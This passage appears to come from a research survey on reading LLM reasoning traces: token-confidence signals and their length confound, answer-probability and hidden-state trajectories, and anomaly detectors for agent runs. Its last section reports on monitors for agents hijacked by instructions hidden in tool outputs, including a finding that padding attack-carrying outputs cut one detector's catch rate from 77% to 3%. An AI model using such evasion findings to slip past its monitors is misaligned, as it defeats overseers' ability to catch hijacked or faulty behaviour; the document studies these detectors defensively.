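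Spectral analysis quantifies this by describing a signal as a sum of waves and measuring the strength, or power, of the slow and fast ones. In white noise, where successive values are independent, all frequencies have equal power. In 1/f noise, power is inversely proportional to frequency, so slow waves dominate. When power is plotted against frequency on logarithmic axes, white noise has a slope of 0 and 1/f noise a slope of −1. Mallappa measured slopes of about −0.8 on MATH500 and −0.7 on GSM8K, so the confidence signal is much closer to 1/f noise than to white noise.

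Two controls show that this drift is enough to explain the effect. Mallappa took traces of at least 6,144 tokens and computed DeepConf's score on the first 2,048 tokens, then on progressively longer portions. By 6,144 tokens, the score had fallen by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which keeps every value but removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

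The second control instead keeps the power of every wave but shifts each wave by a random amount, so the drift is as strong as before but no longer follows the reasoning. The score then fell by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than in the real traces. We should therefore expect the score to fall whenever the signal drifts, even if the reasoning doesn't break down.

This explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 traces, the rank correlation with length is −0.50 for the lowest window's confidence but only −0.08 for average confidence, so most of the dependence comes from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces are shorter than one window, so their DeepConf score is just their average confidence. Average confidence also falls with length on GSM8K, with a correlation of −0.50, so taking the minimum explains little of the dependence there.

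### What remains after removing length

Wrong traces have relatively more rapid fluctuation in token confidence from one token to the next. Mallappa scored traces by how little power they had at the highest frequencies (periods of two to four tokens). After the effect of length was removed, this score had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. The interval for GSM8K includes 0.5, which is chance level, and combining the score with length did not improve on length alone.

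A classifier that learned weights for eight frequency bands kept 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500, where it had few problems to learn from. Correct traces also had somewhat more power at periods of about 18 tokens. Mallappa suggests this could be the rhythm of short sentences or equation steps, but did not test this.

Bulut looked for similar information early in the trace. A baseline that used only the problem's difficulty, its wording and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and spectral features, raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so the experiment detected no statistically significant gain but could have missed a moderate one.

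The dips at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" are much easier to see. Confidence drops to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average on MATH500, and 1.0 on GSM8K, then recovers over about 50 tokens. The dips have the same shape in correct and wrong traces, although Fu and colleagues had pointed to such words as signs of trouble. Wrong traces contain only slightly more dips per thousand tokens than correct ones (6.7 versus 5.8 on MATH500, and 7.7 versus 6.9 on GSM8K).

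Hedging words look far more useful when their count isn't adjusted for length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging expressions in traces from Qwen3-8B on MATH500. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611, which agrees with Mallappa's finding of a small difference in how often such words occur.

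### Voting and early stopping

Mallappa also tested whether voting among only the highest-scoring traces improved the final answer, and found that no score helped consistently. On MATH500, accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 92.0%, depending on the score and how many traces were kept, compared with 92.0% for voting among all traces. On GSM8K, it ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0%.

MATH500 is a poor test of whether token confidence tells us more than trace length. Only 92.5% of its problems had a correct trace among the 16, so even a perfect way of choosing traces could have answered just one more problem out of 200 correctly. GSM8K left more room for improvement, since 98.0% of its problems had at least one correct trace.

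For early stopping, Mallappa compared DeepConf's rule with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a noisy signal. Four complete traces set the normal mean and standard deviation of confidence for the problem. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which a token's confidence lies above that mean, the detector computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - z_t - \kappa), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

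and stops the trace when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The constant $\kappa$ makes the detector ignore small drops. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the values −2, −1, 1 and 1 give sums of 1.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Low confidence adds to the sum and normal confidence reduces it, so a short dip soon stops mattering. The 0 does the same job as in the Smith-Waterman rule and lets the sum start afresh.

CUSUM did not beat the much simpler method of sampling fewer traces:

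| MATH500 | Accuracy at 70% of the full token cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer traces | 90.8% |
| CUSUM | 89.4% |
| DeepConf's 2,048-token window | 88.7% |

On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, a difference of about two problems. Mallappa notes that the experiment can't detect differences below about one point, so the safest reading is that the detectors offered no advantage. Cutting off every trace at a fixed length did far worse than any of these methods. Long traces are less likely to be right, but many of them still add a correct vote.

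### Does a fixed window at the end avoid the problem?

Mallappa did not test Chronos, whose input is the same size for every trace longer than 2,048 tokens. Above that length, extra tokens give a trace no more chances to produce a low value, so they no longer tend to lower its minimum.

Length can still affect what the network receives. The last 2,048 tokens are 68% of a 3,000-token trace but only 14% of a 15,000-token one, so the window may contain most of the solution in the shorter trace and little more than the final checks in the longer one. Confidence near the end may also be lower in long traces, as average confidence was on GSM8K. Mallappa also compared length with DeepConf's tail confidence, a plain average over the same window, and length matched or beat that too. A trained network can use more information from the window than its average, so this result is only indirect evidence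 about Chronos.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) presents NeuralConf, the method most similar to Chronos. It is also a convolutional network that reads the last 2,048 confidence values, and its main experiments use the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa's. Liu, Liu and Ran slid a 64-token window along the traces and found that windows nearer the end predicted correctness better. Every window had the same number of values, so the amount of data can't explain the trend. But the values in a window can still be lower when the trace is longer, so length may contribute. Difficulty may contribute as well, because the AUROCs pool traces from different problems.

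NeuralConf pads traces shorter than 2,048 tokens with zeros and leaves the padding out when it averages its features. However, its filters still pass over the boundary between the zeros and the real signal, which could reveal where a short trace begins.

Compared with majority voting, NeuralConf raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each test had 300 questions, so these gains amount to about two questions or fewer. Chronos's larger gains came on harder problems, where majority voting left more room for improvement.

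To test how much of those gains depends on length, one could hold a vote among the 12 shortest of the 128 traces and compare the results with those from the 12 best-scoring traces, which Chronos keeps.

### Larger models

Mallappa studied one small model on fairly easy problems and does not claim that DeepConf fails on the larger models and harder competitions where it did well. Other studies cover larger models but use different scores.

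Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on AIME25. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and subtracted the average confidence in the first part from that in the last. Confidence rose more in correct traces than in wrong ones. The score doesn't use a minimum, so the mechanism that Mallappa found in DeepConf can't produce this difference. The difference is the best sign here that larger models' confidence reflects something besides trace length, although the score could still depend on length for other reasons.

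Althoubi's results are less encouraging for weighted voting. Althoubi tried seven ways to weight the votes, including by token entropy, log-probability and trace length, on five benchmarks with eight open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. But Althoubi used only eight traces per problem and weighted them all, whereas Chronos and the most successful versions of DeepConf discard 90% of a much larger set.

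Trace length predicted correctness well for all eight models on MATH500, with AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929. These are higher than Mallappa's 0.715, probably because they also reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Length was a much weaker baseline on multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs between 0.521 and 0.798.

Picking the shortest trace can also beat picking the most confident one. *DTS* (2025) found this for every model and dataset it tested, but its confidence score sums values over the whole trace, so the score depends on length. In *U-Space* (2026), which used 24 factual questions, adding filler such as "1, 2, 3" to the reasoning steadily raised uncertainty scores that sum over tokens, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

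The relation between length and correctness can even reverse. *HyPER* (2026) stopped low-confidence traces early, and among the traces that remained, the correct ones were longer than the wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that low-confidence steps often reveal faulty reasoning before the trace gets long. Selection may also contribute, since a long trace has to pass the confidence test more times and the few that pass are unusually good. A rule that prefers short traces would then favor the wrong ones, so length is a fair baseline only if the analyst measures how it relates to correctness on the same traces that the confidence score ranks.

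## What do the paths of answer probabilities and hidden states add?

Token confidence reveals little about which answer a model is heading towards. Two other trajectories reveal more. One tracks the probability of each possible answer as the trace grows, and the other tracks the model's hidden states. Both take more work to record than token probabilities, so they are worth recording only if they add information that token probabilities and trace length don't provide.

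### Answer-distribution trajectories

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, cut a trace after $k$ tokens, let the model continue from there $N$ times and counted the final answers. The estimated probability of answer $a$ at that cut is

$$\hat{p}_k(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[Y_i = a]$$

where $Y_i$ is the answer that continuation $i$ reaches. They used 16 continuations at each cut and made a cut every 16 tokens, starting before the first token of the trace.

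Each continuation includes further reasoning, so these probabilities show where the model is likely to end up. Making the model answer immediately gives very different results. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models that had to do so solved 14% of grade-school problems after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the full trace. Sampled continuations would average about 56% correct wherever the trace was cut, because they finish the reasoning as the original traces did.

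Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues summarise a trajectory with four kinds of measure:

- Exploration is the effective number of answers in play, $\exp(H(p_k))$, averaged over the cuts. It is 1 if one answer has all the probability and 2 if two answers have half each.
- Revision is the number of times the leading answer changes. A separate count covers returns to an earlier leader.
- Motion is the total change in the probabilities. Between neighbouring cuts, the change is $J_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)|$, and the sum of these changes is the path length. Directness is the change from the first cut to the last, divided by the path length.
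- Commitment is the earliest cut after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8, given as a fraction of the trace.

Suppose a model is looking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and its only candidates are 21 and 12. Here are three possible traces, each with four cuts:

| Trace | Probability of 21 | Switches | Path length | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 21 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
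| Holds 12 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Changes to 21 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three have the same entropy at every cut (0.61, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33), because entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread. Yet "Holds 21" and "Holds 12" have opposite leading answers throughout. The four measures can't distinguish these two either, since none of them depends on which answer is correct.

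### Types of success and failure

To tell such traces apart, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues check when the correct answer is in the lead. They then compare this with the answer that the original trace gave:

| Type | Correct answer leads at the start | Correct answer leads at the end | Trace's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Yes, and throughout | Yes | Right |
| Rescue | No | Yes | Right |
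| Detour success | Yes, but loses the lead for a while | Yes | Right |
| Fragile success | Either | No | Right |
| Never discovered | No, and never does | No | Wrong |
| Escape | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | No, but leads at some point | No | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | Either | Yes | Wrong |

If the three example traces answer 21, 12 and 21, they are, in order, a stable success, a "never discovered" failure and a rescue. The first cut comes before any reasoning, so its 16 continuations are 16 fresh attempts at the question. Many traces may therefore be stable successes only because their questions are easy.

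Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues connect escapes and failed rescues with overthinking, in which a model reasons its way out of a correct answer, but both also occur by chance. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.75 at some cut, a quarter of the traces that continue from that point will end with a wrong answer. The probability of the correct answer at the next cut, averaged over all the ways the trace could continue, is the same as at this one. An escape therefore can't show that the model should have stopped earlier.

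A better test compares stopping with continuing from the same point. *VERS* (2026) did this on 387 questions. It asked the model for its current answer at each paragraph break and treated the answer as settled once four answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Stopping there lowered accuracy, so some of the later reasoning was correcting mistakes.

### Sixteen models on four benchmarks

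In the main experiment in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters answered grade-school word problems, simpler arithmetic problems, competition algebra and multiple-choice science questions. Each model produced one trace of up to 600 tokens per question. Models with similar accuracy had different mixtures of the eight types. Traces from different models could also have similar entropy curves but different leading answers, as in the toy example.

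The next table breaks down the variation in four of the measures. The values are standard deviations, and a step here is the interval from one cut to the next.

| Source of variation | Answers in play | Switches per step | Path length per step | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.529 | 0.160 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Task | 0.323 | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| Combination of model and task | 0.466 | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.167 |
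| Traces within one model and task | 1.09 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.322 |

For every measure, traces from one model on one task differ more from each other than the models' averages do. With the values for switches squared, differences between traces from the same model and task account for 60% of the variance, and differences between models account for 21%. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that a model has no single characteristic profile on a task.

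However, the last row mixes differences between questions, luck in how a trace turns out, and noise from using only 16 continuations. The noise can be large. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers at every cut. The measured leader would still change at 64% of the steps (a tie counts as a change), and the path length would grow by 0.14 per step. Sampling several traces per question and repeating the continuations at each cut would separate the three sources of variation.

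The most accurate quarter of the model-task pairs had fewer candidate answers than average, switched between them less and settled on one earlier. The quarter with the shortest traces showed the opposite pattern, which the paper presents as a sign that different goals favour different profiles. But the short-trace profile looks more like guessing by weak models than efficient reasoning, because that quarter averaged only 56 tokens per trace and 18.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% accuracy for the most accurate quarter.

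Instruction tuning also changes the profile. In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version had fewer candidate answers on average, switched between them less, committed to one earlier and was more accurate than the base version. The paper does not test whether the profile of a single trace predicts its correctness better than length does, and it leaves open whether the profile has any practical benefit.

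### The cost of sampling, and cheaper versions

A trace of 600 tokens has 39 cuts, so it needs 39 × 16 = 624 continuations. If each is as long as the rest of the original trace, the model writes about 185,000 extra tokens, roughly 300 times the length of the trace. Doubling the length of the trace roughly quadruples the number of extra tokens, because there are twice as many cuts and the continuations are twice as long.

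*STEP* (2026) adds the words "Final Answer:" after each step and computes the probabilities of the candidate answers in one pass through the model. This takes much less compute than sampling continuations, but it measures what the model would answer immediately. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead cuts each trace once and regenerates the rest. The original answer is more likely to reappear if it is correct, so even one extra continuation can help to judge it.

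### Hidden states as a path

With one hidden-state vector $h_t$ per step, a trace becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. The move from one step to the next is $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Its length $\|v_t\|$ shows how far the state moved, and the cosine of the angle between two successive moves shows how much the direction changed:

$$\cos\theta_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\|v_t\| \, \|v_{t-1}\|}$$

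A cosine of 1 means that the path went straight on, and −1 means that it turned back. For example, a two-dimensional path through (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0) makes two moves of length 5. The cosine between them is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28, a turn of 106 degrees. The straight line from start to end has length 6 and the path has length 10, so the path's directness is 6/10 = 0.6.

Researchers use "curvature" for several quantities. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it for the cosine, so their curvature is high when the path is straight. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) use it for 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, which is 0.32 in the example.

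*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) measures the turning angle between successive vectors of raw next-token scores. It uses this angle only as a diagnostic, alongside a causal test that blocks the model's attention to an earlier passage at a chosen point and measures how its predictions change. A bend in the path does not by itself show that something important happened there.

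### Longer paths are less direct

The shape of a path also depends on how many moves it has. If all moves had the same length and unrelated directions, the distance from start to end would grow with the square root of the number of moves. Directness would then fall from about 0.10 after 100 moves to 0.05 after 400, with no change in the model's behavior.

Gjølbye and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, on 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability. They recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers and took the median result. To remove the effect of length from directness, they subtracted the value predicted from the logarithm of the trace's length, much as Mallappa did for token confidence.

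On programming problems, the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before this correction and +0.41 after it. Harder problems therefore appeared to produce more wandering paths only because their traces were longer. The comparison models' corrected correlation was −0.04. The two groups differed less in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and hardly at all in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24). Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected values because the size of the difference between the groups depended on the form of the correction.

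### Predicting whether the answer is right

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path of hidden states predicts a correct answer. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve grade-school problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each step marker and just before the answer. Early in the solution, the hidden state moved about the same distance whether the solution was correct or incorrect (170.1 and 169.8 from the first step to the second). The last move was longer in correct solutions (115.0 compared with 101.6).

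A classifier that used the last move and the final state reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps alone and 0.765 for features based on token predictions. It still reached 0.847 after the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so length explains little of its success. However, the final state alone averaged 0.81 over the layers, close to the path's 0.83. The experiment used one solution per problem, so the classifier may partly be detecting hard problems.

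The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on competition problems, 0.64 on general multiple-choice questions and 0.60 on the original type of problem without the fixed step format.

In Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, the effect of difficulty is easier to estimate. They used 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest questions from MATH500, with three traces per question. Seven features of the path, such as its average position and speed, predicted correctness from the first 20% of the tokens. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, they did worse than the label "easy" or "hard" would have done:

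| Model size | Path features, first 20% | Path features, first 64 tokens | "Easy" or "hard" label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The last column follows from the accuracies that Masoomi and colleagues report for the two groups. The 64-token version is a useful control because it uses the same number of tokens from every trace, whereas 20% of a long trace is more text than 20% of a short one. The two difficulty levels don't seem to fully explain the predictive performance in the smallest and largest models, but comparing attempts at the same question would be a more convincing test.

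### Finding the first wrong step

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the step at which a solution first goes wrong. They average the hidden states over each step and assume that correct reasoning makes similar kinds of moves, so that the first error stands out. Their measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is the average squared distance between a step's position and recent moves, written $\phi_t$, and those of correct steps:

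$$S(t) = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[(\phi_t - Y)^{\top} A \,(\phi_t - Y)\right]$$

where $Y$ is drawn from the correct steps and $A$ sets the weight of each direction. In practice, a small neural network learns from features that approximate this cost, such as the speed and acceleration of the path.

There are two versions. The "teacher" centres each trace on the average of its correct steps, so someone has to label those steps before it can run, even at test time. Alvarez and Baheri therefore treat it as an upper bound. The "student" is a recurrent network that learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone. These are the results on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled errors:

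| Detector | AUROC for wrong steps | First error found correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with labels at test time | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| Linear classifier on each step | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46.3% |

The student is better than token entropy at ranking steps but worse at finding the first error. It did much better on PRM800K, another set of labelled solutions, with an AUROC of 0.998. However, the published comparison has no baseline for length or step position, and every step after the first error counts as wrong. In a five-step solution with an error at step three, ranking later steps as more suspicious would give a perfect AUROC. The student reads the whole solution, so it could learn some of this link between position and label.

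The student also fails to transfer to other models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on hidden states from one of three models and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 0.334 and 0.585, compared with about 0.94 when they tested it on the same model.

### Deciding when an agent should think

Liang and colleagues use the geometry of hidden states to decide when an agent should reason at length. Their main test is tau-Bench, which simulates customers asking an agent to change an order or a flight booking. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which can write a reasoning trace before acting or skip it. Liang and colleagues took one hidden state per turn, at the end of the customer's message, and switched reasoning on when the cosine between successive changes in that state fell below a threshold.

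They report that geometric signals raised task success from 24.1% to 39.6% and used 11.2% fewer tokens. But 24.1% is the result for an agent that never reasons at length, and 39.6% comes from choosing the better of two geometric signals in each of the four settings. Averages over the four settings give a fairer comparison:

| When the agent reasons at length | Task success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
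| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns, then when the cosine is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| First two turns, then when the variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% | 96,400 |

The cosine rule scores about 4 percentage points higher than reasoning on every turn and uses 12% fewer tokens. However, most of its gain over never reasoning comes from the first two turns, before the rule can apply. The thresholds differ between settings. For the smaller model on retail tasks, the published figure comes from the best of the thresholds tried, so it is probably slightly too high.

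It is less clear that the signals detect approaching failure. The variance slope measures whether the hidden states spread out as the conversation continues. Liang and colleagues found a higher slope in successful conversations, yet their rule switches reasoning on when the slope is high. So if the rule helps, it can't be simply because it picks out conversations that look like failures. Comparing it with a rule that switches reasoning on equally often, but at random turns, would show how much the timing matters.

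Failed conversations were also longer. Liang and colleagues take one state per turn, which they argue removes the effect of length. This stops long messages from adding extra points to the path, but a longer conversation still has more late turns in its average. Comparing conversations at the same turn number, as Liang and colleagues do for mathematics problems, avoids this.

### Why distances between hidden states are hard to interpret

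The choice of layer can change the result. Sun and colleagues measured distances in the last layer, Masoomi and colleagues used a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, and Liang and colleagues picked a different layer for each model. If an analyst tries many layers and reports the best one, the result will look better by chance. Gjølbye and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing five layers in advance and reporting the median.

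Distances also depend on the scale of each coordinate. If one coordinate varies by hundreds and the others by less than 1, that coordinate determines nearly all of the distance, even if it has nothing to do with the reasoning. Cosines ignore the overall size of a vector, but a large coordinate can still dominate them. Rescaling each coordinate prevents this but can amplify noise.

Pooling, which reduces a step's token states to one vector, has a similar effect. An average over 100 tokens is steadier than one over five, so short steps may seem to jump around more. Using only the last token avoids averaging but makes the result depend on how the step ends.

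Different models do not share coordinates either. The fifth number in one model's hidden state need not mean the same thing as the fifth number in another's, and the vectors may have different lengths. This is a likely reason Alvarez and Baheri's student failed on other models. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers for the step number usually transferred well between three models, but all three were versions of the same Llama model.

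For each step, *How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar every token is to every other token, rather than comparing coordinates directly. It then measures how much these similarities change from one layer to the next, and defines the total change as the step's "energy". Rotating or uniformly rescaling the hidden states doesn't affect the energy, but its values still vary between models, from about 2–7 for a Llama model to 10–27.5 for a Gemma model.

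Combining energy with the token count also did little to improve the detection of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues compared F1 scores for the token count with and without energy. For the Llama model, adding energy raised the score from 0.514 to 0.532 on grade-school problems but lowered it from 0.580 to 0.491 on yes-or-no questions.

### Cost and access

| | Answer probabilities | Hidden states |
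|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to continue the trace from any cut | Model weights |
| Work for a 600-token trace | 624 continuations with the settings above | One pass through the model |
| Other requirements | Final answers that a program can compare | Usually labelled traces to train a classifier |
| Comparison between models | Direct, because the answers are the same | Difficult, because the coordinates differ |

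Hidden states take far less computation than answer probabilities but can take a lot of storage. The archive that Gjølbye and colleagues published is about 3 terabytes, even though they kept only every tenth token and five layers. Answer probabilities need almost no storage, and a person can read them directly.

Outsiders usually can't record either path for a hosted model, but they can pass the text of its solution through an open-weight model and record that model's paths instead. Alvarez and Baheri's detector can work this way. Like token probabilities from a second model, these paths may help find mistakes in the text, but they don't show how the first model produced it.

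## When is a trace abnormal, and how many alarms are false?

To use a confidence signal or a distance between traces as a warning, an analyst must decide which values count as abnormal. This requires a reference set, a collection of traces that represent normal behaviour. The toy trace Z (PVCA) is abnormal compared with X (PCVA) and Y (PCCCVA), but it would be normal for a model that often verifies first.

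### Three types of anomaly

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, distinguish three types of anomaly in time series, which also apply to traces:

- A point anomaly is a single step unlike anything in the reference set, such as a command to delete files in a run that only has to look up a phone bill.
- A contextual anomaly is a step that would be normal elsewhere. The early V in Z is an example.
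- A collective anomaly is a sequence whose steps each look normal. In the trace with 50 computing steps, no single C is odd, but in Chang and colleagues' Markov chain only about one run of computing in 14 million would get that long.

A detector that scores each step separately can find only the first type. Comparing each step with the one before it also finds Z, but not the runaway trace.

### Unusual does not mean wrong

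A popular benchmark published by Numenta contains New York taxi demand from July 2014 to January 2015. Its labels mark five anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) identifies at least seven other events that stood out as much, including Labor Day and street protests. Unusual demand on these days doesn't mean anything was wrong with the taxis or the data.

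Legitimate work can also resemble an attack. When a service fails, engineers may request emergency access and run commands on live systems, as an intruder would. The test data in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) include such incidents, along with service launches and nightly backups, so that researchers can trace each false alarm to a cause.

*DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector for agents hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read. The detector gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99, so a stricter threshold would not remove most of them. Some came from routine security patches and clean-up commands. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that language models investigating computer logs also flag a lot of harmless activity, apparently because they react strongly to odd names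 and high volumes.

A correct result can also hide a fault. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 runs of agents built on six models. Among the runs that passed an automatic check of the task, a language model labelled 9.33% as having a fault in the process, such as saving data before resolving an ambiguity. Even people find such faults hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed about whether 22 of 300 runs were faulty, nearly as many as the 25 that were labelled faulty in the end.

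### Building a baseline

A model's traces differ even when the task stays the same, so a baseline should start with repeated samples from the same prompt. Suppose an analyst has 20 normal traces and one new one. For each of the 21 traces, the analyst computes the average distance to the other 20, and flags the new trace if its average is the largest. If the new trace is normal, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the most distant, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. To guarantee a rate of 1%, the analyst needs 99 normal traces, and for 0.01%, 9,999.

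Analysts rarely have so many samples of one prompt, so they pool traces from different prompts. The pooled traces should match the new one in length and problem difficulty. Otherwise a trace may look abnormal only because its problem is hard, as happened with some of the confidence and hidden-state measures.

Negative controls are changes that should make no difference, such as rewording the prompt or labelling the same trace twice. The distances they produce estimate the noise floor. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar control, which added 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried each attack. The agents' recorded actions stayed the same, but one detector caught only 3% of the attacks, down from 77%. It had relied heavily on attacked runs having short tool outputs.

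Positive controls are changes that should make a large difference, such as inserting a wrong result, swapping in a trace from another problem or repeating a step 50 times. Plain DTW misses the repeated step. If a method misses its positive controls, finding no anomalies in real traces is weak evidence that there are none.

### Detectors trained on normal runs

Labelled anomalies are scarce, so many detectors learn only from normal runs. They can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but they may also flag runs that are unusual but harmless.

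In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small recurrent network on 5,752 good agent runs, each a list of actions for a task such as changing a phone contract. The network reads a run step by step. It learns to give a task and its run similar vectors, and to reconstruct the steps from the run's vector. A run should then stand out as abnormal if it doesn't suit its task or if the network reconstructs it badly.

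For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into good runs. In one example, a run that should only change a customer's phone services also searches for new apps and checks for tower maintenance. On 1,000 good and 836 corrupted runs, the detector caught 91% of the corrupted runs (its recall), and 94% of its alarms were real (its precision, which is different from the precision of process models described earlier). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.92. These figures imply false alarms on about 5% of the good runs.

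The result may not carry over to other faults, because Advani chose the alarm threshold using runs that GPT-5 had corrupted in the same way. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, and the published comparison has no baseline that uses length alone. The detector caught 86% of 3,802 attack runs and 92% of 184 failure logs from outside sources, but neither source included normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have caught 100%.

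*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit rules from normal runs instead. A program works out the usual order of tool calls and splits the runs into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedics referral. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unknown unit or breaks a condition.

TraceAegis was tested on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. The data for each agent include 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs call tools in an order not found in normal runs. The other half use a familiar order that doesn't suit the request, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department.

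With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis scored an F1 of 0.965 on patient runs and 0.932 on purchase runs. Its scores imply false-alarm rates of about 3% and 7%. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the rate on patient runs was about 36%, so performance depends heavily on the language model. Run length may also help distinguish abnormal runs here, since normal patient runs average 4.7 tool calls and the two kinds of abnormal run average 3.4 and 6.6. In a separate test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the order or content of steps, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that test.

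### Detectors trained on labelled anomalies

A detector trained on both good and faulty runs can learn what separates them, but it may miss types of fault absent from its training data. Liu and colleagues created the faulty half of the data for their detector, TrajAD, by planting faults in good runs, usually not near the start. A language model then continued each run in a way consistent with its fault. They paired each faulty run with its original and used 90% of the data to train Qwen3-4B.

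On the remaining runs, training raised the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs from 70.4 to 81.8. The score for finding the first faulty step and reproducing its content rose from 5.5 to 53.8. If the reported precision and recall refer to the faulty runs, TrajAD flags about 17% of normal runs.

Liu and colleagues also trained TrajAD without any tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on such tasks. Its detection score was almost as high as with full training (83.1 compared with 83.8), but its score for finding the faulty step fell from 52.5 to 38.3.

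TrajAD could learn to detect a change of writer instead of the fault itself. Another model wrote the ending of each faulty run, while each normal run keeps its original ending, so the writer changes at about the step TrajAD has to find. Researchers could test for this by having the same model continue some runs without a planted fault.

### Do synthetic anomalies resemble real ones?

An inserted step is often unrelated to the steps around it, while a real fault can develop gradually from a misunderstanding, with each step following plausibly from the last.

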